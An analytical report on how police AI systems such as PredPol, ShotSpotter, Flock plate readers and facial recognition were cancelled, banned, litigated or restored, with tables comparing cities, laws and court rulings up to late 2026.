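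The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) tested 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018, all for boxes that no officer had visited. A forecast counted as correct if the predicted type of crime occurred in the box during the predicted shift, which lasted just under 12 hours. The reporters enlarged the boxes from about 500 feet across to 600, which favoured the software.

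| Type of crime | Forecasts | Correct forecasts | Crimes reported | Crimes forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All types forecast | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 (10%) |

The overall success rate, which Wired's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) put first, makes the software look worse than it was. The city had only 336 crimes of the relevant types. Even if every one had matched a different forecast, fewer than 1.5 percent of the forecasts would have been correct. The share of crimes that the software predicted is a fairer measure.

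The Markup concluded that PredPol did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", but it seems to have done much better than that for robbery and assault. At any moment, the boxes for those crimes covered roughly 2 percent of Plainfield, yet 14 percent of the crimes fell inside them. The burglary boxes covered nearly 4 percent of the city and contained 7 percent of the burglaries.

Random guessing is a low standard for comparison. Elgin's police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in 2019 that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves. A proper test would compare the software with a simple map of last year's crimes, which the Plainfield study did not do. Geolitica did not respond to the findings.

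### What SoundThinking bought

By the time the Plainfield test came out in October 2023, SoundThinking had hired Geolitica's engineers and was buying some of Geolitica's intellectual property and moving its customers to a similar product. A SoundThinking executive, Sam Klepper, told The Markup that his company "was not interested in and did not purchase the source code" for the forecasts. SoundThinking may not have needed the code, because it had owned a competing product, HunchLab, since 2018. EFF warned that the deal would put the two major prediction technologies under one owner.

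SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how ResourceRouter, formerly HunchLab, uses "AI-driven analysis" to choose a location for an officer to patrol, with a timer that often runs for 15 minutes. This is still place-based prediction, though the company avoids the term. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies predictive policing, had told The Markup in 2021 that the big suppliers of police data systems would keep making predictions and were "just not going to call it predictive policing".

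ResourceRouter appears to be a small part of SoundThinking's business. The company began 2026 with subscriptions worth $95.4 million a year. ShotSpotter accounted for $67.6 million of that and CrimeTracer, a search engine for police records, for $8.1 million. ResourceRouter and at least three other products made up the remaining $19.7 million. In his letter to shareholders, chief executive Ralph Clark described four products as the core of the company, and ResourceRouter was not among them. He hoped to add nearly $18 million in new subscriptions during 2026, with less than $1 million coming from products outside those four.

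The market for place-based prediction as a separate product therefore seems to have shrunk. Campaigners helped make the term "predictive policing" embarrassing. Microsoft and Accenture, which had promoted products for it, distanced themselves from the term when The Markup asked about it. But weak demand from the police probably hurt the market more than the campaigns did, because departments were dropping the products even where nobody had complained. Police can also make these predictions without a separate product, as the LAPD showed when its own analysts took over the work.

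### What losing Chicago cost

ShotSpotter kept growing while some cities dropped it. According to The Marshall Project (2023), it had customers in 88 cities at the end of 2017 and more than 151 at the end of 2022, and federal pandemic relief had paid for much of the recent growth. Suffolk County, New York, removed the system in 2019 and was preparing to bring it back in 2023. By the end of 2025, ShotSpotter covered 178 cities.

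Chicago was the largest customer SoundThinking had ever lost. It brought in about $9 million in 2024, or 9 percent of the company's revenue.

| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $102.0 million | $9.2 million |
| 2025 | $104.1 million | $9.4 million |
| First half of 2025 | $54.2 million | $4.6 million |
| First half of 2026 | $48.1 million | $11.8 million |

SoundThinking (2026) reported record revenue for 2025, its first full year without Chicago as a customer. ShotSpotter launched in ten new cities, and 11 existing customers expanded their coverage. But about $3.5 million of the year's revenue was catch-up revenue from two late renewals by the New York police. Without it, revenue would have fallen slightly.

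The loss also interrupted the company's growth. SoundThinking reported that its fourth-quarter revenue rose from $21.0 million in 2022 to $26.0 million in 2023, partly because it had bought other companies. In the fourth quarter of 2025, revenue was $24.8 million. The company had expected revenue of at least $111 million for all of 2025, but in November it cut that forecast to about $104 million (SoundThinking, 2025).

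SoundThinking did worse the next year. Its *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in August, reports that customers who left or delayed renewing reduced second-quarter revenue by about $2.2 million. That is almost exactly what Chicago used to pay in an average quarter, but this time new sales replaced only half of the loss. SoundThinking cut its 2026 revenue forecast from at least $109 million to between $99 million and $100 million, which is below its 2024 revenue.

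Public opposition may have had little to do with this second drop. SoundThinking did not name the customers, and it blamed the economy and slow purchasing decisions. In April it was still trying to recover a contract with Puerto Rico worth about $2.7 million a year, which it described as a delayed renewal. The company was also already losing money while Chicago was a customer, so the cancellation did not make it unprofitable.

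### The companies that stopped selling to police

In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted their own sales of facial recognition.

Researchers had already published embarrassing audits of software from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. A follow-up in 2019 found that IBM and Microsoft had greatly reduced their errors, but that Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women.

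Amazon correctly objected that classifying a face by gender is a different task from matching it to a database. These audits therefore did not measure how often a police search picks the wrong person. But later in 2019, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-matching programs and found that many produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

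IBM made the broadest promise. Its chief executive told Congress on 8 June that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for a year. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law regulated it.

Amazon made its suspension indefinite in 2021. Its restriction and Microsoft's were both still in force in 2025, and neither company appears to have lifted its restriction since. IBM's promise was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 the company agreed to build a biometric system for the British government that includes face matching for police, and argued that this did not break its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance.

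None of the three companies gave up much. Microsoft said in 2020 that it was not selling facial recognition to American police, and Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon. Police departments could still buy face searches from specialist vendors such as Clearview AI, NEC and DataWorks Plus. Clearview, which built its database from photographs on public websites, was valued at about $225 million in early 2024.

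A company can also abandon its own promise. In 2019 Axon agreed not to put face matching on its body cameras, after its ethics board advised against it. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that match faces against a watchlist.

### Who gains when Flock loses

Clark told SoundThinking's shareholders that controversy over "an incumbent ALPR vendor", evidently Flock, had created "an unusual opportunity" for its competitors. SoundThinking has gained little from it so far. Five customers that had been testing its plate readers began paying for them in 2025, and its target for 2026 was $1.5 million in new annual subscriptions, less than San Diego had been paying each year. Axon, a much larger competitor, had revenue of about $2.1 billion in 2024, a third more than in 2023.

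Flock raised $275 million in March 2025, at a valuation of $7.5 billion, and reported annual revenue of more than $300 million. Most of the cancellations came later, so those figures don't reflect their effect. If the 214 cancelled contracts averaged $100,000 a year, Flock lost roughly $21 million in annual revenue, or about 7 percent. That would hurt a company whose investors expect fast growth, but it is far too little to make plate readers a bad business.

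## When states, courts and nations decide

Flock has kept most of its business because each city's cancellation applied only to that city. A state or national rule covers every police force in its territory, so a vendor can't replace a lost customer with a neighboring one. But a single later vote can reopen the whole market, as happened in Virginia.

### Virginia's one-year ban

In 2021 Virginia forbade its local and campus police to buy or deploy facial recognition unless a state law expressly allowed it. No such law existed, so the Virginia General Assembly's *HB2031* (2021) amounted to a ban from 1 July. The act was a reversal for any force already using the technology, which had to stop, and a pre-emptive ban for all others. The House accepted the governor's amended version by 99 to 1 and the Senate did so unanimously, according to Government Technology.

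EPIC's *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021) pointed out that the State Police could keep using the technology without asking the legislature. The act also did not mention asking another agency to run a search, so a local detective could apparently still have asked the State Police for one, as New Orleans detectives had done in Louisiana.

Virginia legislators voted to lift the ban only eight months after it took effect, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). Under the replacement, which became law in April 2022, police may run a search when they reasonably suspect someone of a crime, among other uses. The state's purchasing office chooses the software, which must have scored at least 98 percent for accuracy in a federal evaluation, according to Plural Policy's *Facial recognition technology;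 authorized uses* (2022). The new law also covers the State Police, which the ban had not covered.

The Security Industry Association, the industry's trade group, called Virginia's law the most stringent of its kind in the country in *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The ACLU of Virginia objected that police could search without a warrant and with little oversight. Both may be right, since many states had no rules at all. The accuracy requirement is weaker than it looks, because software that scores well on a test can still be unreliable when police search with grainy shop video. Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit began with such a video.

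Between the two votes, Virginia elected a Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, who presented himself as a strong supporter of the police, and Republicans won control of the House. Republican gains cannot fully explain why the 2022 bill passed, because it needed Democratic votes in both chambers. It passed the House with 31 Republican and 23 Democratic votes, and the Senate with 11 Republican and 16 Democratic votes. Every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus voted for it.

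A better explanation is that many legislators never wanted a permanent ban. Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* reports that they saw the 2021 law as temporary. The law's text supports this, since it prohibited use "unless and until" the legislature authorised it. Members who wanted to abolish police facial recognition and those who wanted a year to write rules for it could both vote yes, so the 99–1 result made the ban look much safer than it was.

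### What the German court objected to

Germany's states run most of its policing, and Hesse's police were already using analysis software from Palantir, the company that gave free software to New Orleans. The software searches and connects records from separate police databases. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil liberties group that published *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*, challenged the 2018 state law that allowed this. Hamburg had a similar law but had not started using the software.

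On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that both laws were unconstitutional. Its argument, set out in the headnotes to *Automated data analysis* (2023), begins with the right to informational self-determination, which gives people control over how others use their personal data. When police run stored data through automated analysis, they interfere with the rights of everyone whose data they use, even if they collected each record lawfully.

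The court then asked how serious the interference is. That depends partly on how intrusively the police got the data and whether they are now using it for a different purpose. It also depends on the kind and amount of data and the method of analysis, as Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) explained in *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023). A more serious interference needs a stronger justification.

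Someone who reports a burglary, for example, gives the police a name and address so that they can catch the burglar. If software later uses that record to look for connections among suspected drug dealers, the victim may turn up in an investigation because of a shared address. The court held that the two states had set too low a threshold for such analysis, though it did not forbid it. Police must first have an "identifiable danger", according to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023).

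American plaintiffs in Pasco County and Detroit needed a home visit or an arrest to complain about. Under the German approach, the analysis itself affects a person's rights, so a witness whose name raised a score in Pasco's database would have had grounds to object before anybody visited.

Hesse kept its Palantir software despite the ruling. The court struck down the law in Hamburg, where police were not using such software, but gave Hesse until 30 September to rewrite its own. The court's president, Stephan Harbarth, said that states could still create a legal basis for this kind of analysis, according to VOI's *German Constitutional Court Says The Use Of Automated Data Analysis By Police*. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported that Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced the same day that he would use the judgment to draft a law for Bavaria's planned analysis system.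 Hesse passed a revised law later that year, and Bavaria's police began using their own Palantir system in 2024.

### The European Union's two bans

The European Union's AI Act contains two prohibitions aimed at police, both in force since 2 February 2025. They apply across national borders, and no member state can repeal them by itself.

One rule prohibits AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of the person's character. It applies both to companies that sell such systems and to police who use them. According to Mondaq's *Prohibited AI Practices*, police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

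The word "solely" gives police forces a lot of room to avoid the ban. Chicago's Strategic Subject List probably comes closest to what the act forbids, but a force with a similar list could argue that its officers also considered other information before acting. Pasco's sheriff could have pointed to the analysts who reviewed the computer's results. Los Angeles's Operation LASER was scored by hand, so it might not count as AI.

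The EU AI Act's ban covers forecasts about individuals, so it does not apply to place-based prediction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the act does not prohibit crime forecasting in general. Under this rule, a European police force could therefore buy a product like PredPol, even if it created the feedback loop that worried campaigners in Santa Cruz and Oakland.

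The other ban covers live facial recognition by police in public places. The act's *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* allows it for only three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

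Even then, the country must have passed its own law permitting the use, and police may look only for specific people. They also need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without it but must request it within 24 hours. The ban applies to use, so companies may still sell the technology. It also does not cover facial recognition searches made after the event, the kind that led to the wrongful arrests in Detroit.

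No regulator appears to have penalised a police force under either ban by late 2026. Regulators have been able to impose fines since August 2025, but each country decides whether they can fine its public bodies. Without a public case, nobody knows how a court would interpret "solely".

### Britain's live facial recognition after Bridges

Britain has left the European Union, and its police use live facial recognition far more freely than the AI Act would allow, even though campaigners won a major case against the technology in 2020.

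South Wales Police had used the technology about 50 times between 2017 and 2019, scanning an estimated 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near two of those deployments and sued. He lost in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). The judges found that:

- Officers had too much discretion, because no clear rules said where they could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist.
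- The force's data protection assessment wrongly assumed that the cameras did not interfere with privacy rights.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence that it was.

Bridges lost on whether the technology's benefits justified the intrusion, which was the question that mattered most for its future. The judges thought the benefits were potentially great and the effect on Bridges minor. They were comparing a benefit to the whole public with the effect on one man. It would have been fairer to count everyone whose face the cameras scanned, although the effect on each of them may also have been small.

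The police did not appeal, because they could meet every objection by improving their paperwork. In 5 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal gives important judgment concerning the use of facial recognition*, the lawyers who had represented the police wrote that the judgment "signposts the amendments" the police needed to make.

London's Metropolitan Police made such amendments. Its 2024 policy allows live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hot spots, in security operations such as those at major events, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also sets out who can go on a watchlist and which senior officers must approve each deployment.

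Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged this policy. Thompson, a Black community worker, had walked past the cameras near London Bridge in February 2024, and the system had matched him to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. When he refused to give fingerprints, officers threatened to arrest him. Thompson and Carlo lost in April 2026, when the High Court held in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) that the new rules fixed the faults identified in Bridges's case.

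The claimants had argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion. They did not ask the court whether the scanning was proportionate or whether it discriminated. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) criticises how much this left unanswered. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

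Meanwhile, the technology has spread. Parliament's research office, POST, reported that 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it by March 2026, and that police scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024. The government is paying for 40 more camera vans, which would bring the total to 50, and London's police first used it at a protest in May 2026, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026).

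The police's accuracy figures are strong. In the year to 2025, London's live facial recognition system produced 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and officers made 962 arrests. The force had made more than 2,100 arrests by April 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

But eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant (BBC, *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*). Even in a sample that small, chance would produce eight or more only about 1 percent of the time if 40 percent of the people scanned had been Black. The software may be at fault, or Black people may make up a large share of the watchlist, which would mean more faces that a Black passer-by could be mistaken for.

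The evidence on crime is weaker. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in six months, and recorded crime there fell by 10.5 percent from the year before. Without a similar area for comparison, it is impossible to know how much of that fall the cameras caused.

Britain still has no statute that specifically governs police use of facial recognition. On 4 November 2026 the government promised one in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police would have to believe that wanted people could be in the area before using facial recognition there, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. William Webster, who oversees police cameras and biometrics, welcomed the plan but asked what powers and money the watchdog would have (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, *Commissioner's statement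 on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)). By mid-November the government had not put the bill before Parliament.

The timing favours the police, because many forces will already have vans, trained officers and arrests to cite by the time Parliament votes. A ban would then be a nationwide reversal, and the government has already called the technology the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching.

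### Can Washington override American cities?

The US federal government has repeatedly tried to limit state and local AI laws since 2025. As of December 2026, none of these attempts appears to have invalidated a city's rules on police technology.

The first and broadest attempt was a provision in the 2025 budget bill that would have blocked state AI regulation for ten years. The House version also named local governments, so vendors might have used it against city bans. The Senate removed the provision by 99 to 1, and Congress later left a similar one out of the annual defence bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

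President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* explains that an order cannot cancel a state law by itself. This one sets priorities for suing states and directs officials to draft a law for Congress, which should exempt states' own purchases and use of AI. The lawyers Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025) likewise expected rules on state governments' use of AI to survive, in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*. A police department's purchase of facial recognition seems to fall within that exception.

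Two drafts in Congress followed in 2026:

| Draft | What it would do to state laws | Likely effect on city police rules |
|---|---|---|
| House, June | Block laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years | Little, since the city rules limit how police use a product |
| Senate, September | Override state AI laws, while letting Washington block unsafe models | Depends on how the final text defines an AI law |

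The wording of the House draft comes from Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft had sponsors from both parties, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate plan was still under negotiation when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described it. Congress does not appear to have passed either.

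City rules on police technology are harder for Congress to override than rules for AI companies. When San Diego ends its plate readers, it stops buying a product and regulates nobody. To override that decision, Congress would have to stop a city from controlling its own police department, and the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot order states to carry out federal policy. State legislatures have much more power over cities, because cities generally have only the powers their state gives them.

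## Which means ended deployments, and which endings lasted

States can override cities, but local officials have made most of the decisions to drop these systems. The table compares 14 attempts to end or prevent police use of such a system.

| Case | In use? | Decisive event | Who decided | Stated reason | Replacement | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles: LASER (person-based prediction) | Yes | Campaign and critical review | Police chief, 2019 | Inconsistent data, public concern | Programme without a points scheme | Off |
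| Los Angeles: PredPol (place-based prediction) | Yes | Pandemic budget freeze | Police chief, 2020 | Cost | Analysts' own hot spots | Off |
| Chicago: Strategic Subject List (person-based prediction) | Yes | End of federal grant | Police department, 2019 | Unclear | None known | Off |
| Chicago: ShotSpotter (gunshot detection) | Yes | Election of a mayor who opposed it | Mayor, 2024 | Biased policing, little benefit | Promised, not bought | Off, but council wants a replacement |
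| San Diego: first streetlight cameras | Yes | Protest | City, 2020 | Privacy | New cameras, approved 2023 | Off again |
| San Diego: plate readers | Yes | Immigration fears, then a police scandal | Council, 2026 | Lost public trust | None | Off |
| Pasco County: list of offenders (person-based prediction) | Yes | Lawsuit | Sheriff, 2023; settlement, 2024 | Unclear | None known | Off; settlement forbids return |
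| Detroit: facial recognition search | Yes | Wrongful arrests and lawsuit | City, by settlement, 2024 | City denied liability | None | In use under strict rules |
| New Orleans: facial recognition search | Yes, through other agencies | Press exposure | Council, 2020 | Bias and privacy | Live alerts from a private network, until 2025 | Legal again for violent crimes |
| Virginia: local police facial recognition | In some forces | State ban | Legislature, 2021 | Need for rules | Regulated searches | Legal again |
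| San Francisco: facial recognition | No | Pre-emptive ban | Supervisors, 2019 | Bias and civil liberties | Some searches by other agencies | Ban in force, with exemptions |
| Santa Cruz: predictive policing | No, stopped 2017 | Ban | Council, 2020 | Bias | None known | Ban in force when last checked, 2025 |
| Oakland: predictive policing | Never | Pre-emptive ban | Council, 2021 | Bias | None known | Uncertain |
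| Pittsburgh: predictive policing | No, stopped 2019 | Ban with exceptions | Council, 2020 | Bias | None known | Uncertain |

Police were using ten of these systems, at least in some places. Six are no longer in use, three returned in some form, and Detroit never stopped using facial recognition.

An audit, a protest or a scandal can end a deployment only by giving an official a reason to act, and the official might have acted anyway. A council vote or a court order is a clearer cause, but police may not comply with it, and a later vote may undo it.

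### What pushed officials to act

The Los Angeles inspector general reviewed LASER and PredPol in the same audit. The police chief dropped LASER about a month later but kept PredPol for another year. The inspector general had found people on LASER's list with no record of violence, but on PredPol he mainly found that nobody could tell whether it worked. Chicago likewise kept its risk list and ShotSpotter for three years after reports that found no clear benefit. Audits may therefore do more to end a program when they show that a department treated people unfairly than when they find no sign of a benefit, though four cases are too few to be sure.

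*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Data Justice Lab research group, reports that audits elsewhere have also had mixed results. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an outside review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was testing, and then decided not to adopt it. But Australia's "robodebt" system, which wrongly told thousands of people to repay welfare benefits, ran for nearly four years despite several critical reviews.

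Protest preceded the end of San Diego's first streetlight cameras, but the Los Angeles police commission cleared protesters from the room and then voted to keep PredPol.

Loss of funding ended Chicago's risk list and some plate reader programmes. The Institute for Justice (2026), the law firm that sued Pasco's sheriff, keeps a database of local governments that have cancelled plate reader contracts since January 2025. Plano, Texas, disabled its cameras after the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding the technology, and the smaller city of Hewitt also blamed the loss of state money. But Los Angeles still planned to expand LASER after spending nearly all of its grants.

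In San Diego, the exposure of misuse brought the last votes needed to override a veto. In Wisconsin, five police agencies jointly announced that they were ending their contracts after learning that their data had gone out of state. But Boston's police kept starting trials of new plate readers after Flock exposed their data.

Chicago voters ended ShotSpotter indirectly, by electing Brandon Johnson mayor. They later voted in a non-binding referendum to bring gunshot detection back, but the city did not restore it, at least not right away. The vote in League City, Texas, carried more weight because the council had promised beforehand to follow the result.

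### Votes, bans and court cases

San Diego's council vote took effect within a day. Denver's council also voted unanimously against its Flock contract, but the mayor kept the cameras running and the city later bought from Axon.

Police leaders and mayors, as well as councils, are ending plate reader contracts. The Institute for Justice lists 30 cancellations for the first three weeks of October 2026. At least 14 came from a vote by a council or board, eight from a police chief or sheriff, and two from a mayor. It is unclear from the other six entries who decided. Most of the police leaders cited privacy or residents' objections, so councils do not always have to force reluctant departments to give up the cameras.

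A pre-emptive ban succeeds if police stay away from the technology. Nothing suggests that Santa Cruz has gone back to predictive policing. San Francisco officers, however, got around their city's ban on facial recognition by asking other agencies to run searches for them.

The sheriff's list in Pasco County ended after a lawsuit, but the German state of Hesse lost in the Federal Constitutional Court and kept its Palantir software under a new law. A suit can also work before a judge rules. In October 2026 the town council of Cumberland, Rhode Island, voted 6–1 to end its Flock contract after someone sued over a false arrest linked to the company's license plate readers.

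Florida's transportation department revoked permits for license plate readers beside state roads, and at least seven counties and cities then ended their contracts. The state did not have to ban the technology or prove that it harmed anyone, but revoking these permits does not affect cameras on other land.

Cancellations may also encourage more cancellations. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the city would not renew with Flock partly because the system was "less useful" now that other local governments had left. The shared network that helped Flock grow could therefore also speed up its losses. But one mayor's explanation is weak evidence, and Flock still has thousands of customers.

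### Studies of abandoned systems

The closest study of how such campaigns unfold is *The Fall of an Algorithm*, in which Johnson and colleagues built timelines of 40 campaigns against systems ranging from chatbots to welfare software. By early 2024 the owners had abandoned 24 of the systems. The researchers divide a typical campaign into six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

1. Discovery: the public learns that the system exists or that it causes harm.
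2. Diagnosis: critics test it or request records about it.
3. Dissemination: they publicise what they found.
4. Dialogue: the owner answers, often by denying the problem.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to repair, keep or end the system.
6. Death: the owner shuts it down and deals with, or ignores, the people it harmed.

The study also identifies seven factors that affected whether and how fast a system's use ended. They are whether the system was a consumer product or one used on people who might not know about it, what its owner hoped to gain, how many other processes depended on it, whether the public knew of it, whether outsiders could test it, how visible the criticism was, and whether lawmakers and regulators were willing to act.

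Some of these factors fit the police cases well. PredPol was a separate product that few other police tasks depended on, and departments dropped it easily. Heavy reliance on a tool makes an ending less likely but doesn't rule it out. San Diego's detectives relied on plate readers for hundreds of investigations, and the council still ended that program in one evening.

Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems. Court cases took the longest, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care benefits, and their lawyers put in 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. People tend to sue the owners who refuse to give way, and those disputes would probably have been slow under any approach, so the delays don't show that suing is a poor strategy.

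Redden and colleagues found 61 government systems that agencies had paused or cancelled in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to each decision.

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
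| Government concerns about privacy, bias or fairness | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |

With four less common factors included, the systems averaged 2.4 factors each, so the counts can't show which was decisive. For example, nearly every system with a critical official review also had critical press coverage. The legal action figure is also easy to misread, because nine of the 19 cases were city councils passing bans. Of the 61 "cancelled" systems, 18 were probably not in use, since the researchers counted pre-emptive bans and moratoriums on facial recognition.

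A newer study shows how much the answer depends on where researchers look. In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems. They then surveyed people who build or oversee AI and collected 17 more cases, including five systems that organisations had kept but respondents thought should have been dropped.

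| Contributing factor | Public database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Lack of money, staff or other resources | 4 | 9 |

The survey is tiny, and many of its systems never reached the public, so it doesn't prove that ethics rarely matters. But a database of scandals over-represents systems that ended in scandal, because those that ended when somebody left or a budget ran out seldom make the news.

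### Why famous cases mislead

Lists of successful bans can be wrong about why a deployment ended. NACDL lists nine police departments that ended data-driven policing. It dates Pittsburgh's decision to June 2020, amid concerns about racial bias, but the city's pilot had stopped six months earlier. Oakland is also on the list, although it never started using the software. Five of the other departments stopped without a ban. Palo Alto's police, for example, used PredPol's software for three years and said they "didn't get any value" from it.

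Even with accurate dates, studying only the endings can't show what caused them. Suppose 1,000 cities use a product, 100 of them end it, and 40 of those 100 had protests. Two very different situations would produce these numbers:

| | If protests work | If protests make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with protests | 80 | 400 |
| Share of them that ended the product | 50% (40 cities) | 10% (40 cities) |
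| Cities without protests | 920 | 600 |
| Share of them that ended the product | 7% (60 cities) | 10% (60 cities) |

A researcher who looked only at the 100 endings would find protests in 40 percent of them either way. To tell the situations apart, the researcher must also count protests in the cities that kept the product. The 16 surviving systems in Johnson and colleagues' study help a little, because researchers can compare successful campaigns with failed ones. But all 40 systems faced a campaign, so the study can't show how often systems end without one.

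The events of 2020 also make it harder to tell why deployments ended. The pandemic cut city budgets just before George Floyd's murder brought huge protests against the police, and Redden and colleagues conducted their search between February and September of that year. The order of events helps in Los Angeles, where the chief dropped PredPol in April, before the murder. For cities that acted that summer, it is much harder to separate the effect of a lack of money from that of a change in public opinion.

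Officials' explanations don't establish why a deployment ended either. Chappidi and Singh describe Alpaca, a Stanford language model criticized for spreading misinformation. When Stanford took it down, the university's spokesperson publicly mentioned only the running costs. In 2026 an explanation could mislead in the opposite direction, because a sheriff who wants to save money can earn some goodwill by saying that he listened to residents.

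A good comparison would start with every city that used a product in a given year. It would record each audit, protest, lawsuit, budget cut and scandal, and follow the cities until they stopped using the product or the study ended. Some of this data already exists. EFF's Atlas of Surveillance records which police forces have which technologies, and the Institute for Justice records cancellations with dates and reasons. Nobody appears to have collected the same history for cities that kept their plate readers, such as Dunwoody, Georgia, which Lee says stayed with Flock.

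The decisions in Florida and Texas make it easier to test whether state action led cities to leave Flock, because the cities did not choose to lose their state permits or grants. Researchers could compare Florida cities whose cameras stood beside state roads with those whose cameras stood elsewhere, or Texas cities that relied on state money with those that paid for their own cameras. If the affected cities left Flock much more often, the state's action would be the likely reason.

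By late 2021, PredPol had lost 23 of its 38 known police customers. The Institute for Justice counts 284 local governments that cancelled plate readers between January 2025 and 22 October 2026, excluding those that only changed vendor. The list includes at least one city, Newport, Kentucky, twice, and the institute has an interest in a high count because it is suing two cities over plate readers. Even so, the total is only about 4 to 6 percent of Flock's police customers. The periods differ, but most of Flock's customers have stayed through a national backlash, whereas PredPol's left with little publicity.

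### How the means compare

| Means | Evidence that it ends systems | Evidence that endings last |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of money or permits | Strong | Good for Chicago's risk list; unknown for plate readers |
| Council vote | Strong where the mayor complies | Mixed |
| Exposure of misuse | Fairly strong for plate readers | Too recent to judge |
| Lawsuit | Fairly strong, but from few cases | Strong while a settlement is in force |
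| Audit | Mixed | Weak |
| Protest | Hard to separate from other causes | Weak |
| Vote by residents | Limited to a few recent cases | Mixed |
| Pre-emptive ban | None, since nothing is in use | Good where police have little interest in the product |

Loss of money or permits ranks first because its timing is clear and the affected police often had no say in it. Exposure of misuse ranks above audits and protest mainly because San Diego council members changed their votes within days of the scandal there. The scandal might have mattered less in a year without widespread fear of immigration enforcement. Protest may deserve a higher rank than the evidence supports, since it often leads to the audits, lawsuits and votes that are credited with ending deployments.

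How long an ending lasts depends heavily on whether the police want the system back. Police in many cities had found PredPol of little use, and Chicago's police gave up their risk list without resisting. Neither system has returned. But New Orleans and Virginia restored face searches within two years, San Diego approved new streetlight cameras after three, and Suffolk County, New York, was preparing to bring back ShotSpotter after four.

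Legal obstacles matter most for systems that the police value. Pasco's sheriff had defended his list for years, and the settlement now prevents him from restoring it. A council can create a weaker obstacle by requiring a new vote. In September 2026, El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 license plate readers and barred officials from installing more without the council's approval. A later council can still give that approval, as San Diego's did in 2023.

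Some of these systems returned after three or four years, so an ending should probably last at least that long before anyone calls it permanent. Of the reversals in the first table, only those of LASER, PredPol and Chicago's risk list have lasted more than four years, and all three were predictive systems. None of the table's reversals involving facial recognition, plate readers, street cameras or gunshot detection has lasted that long. The oldest plate reader cancellations in the Institute for Justice database will reach four years in 2029.

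## Could the same means restrain more capable AI?

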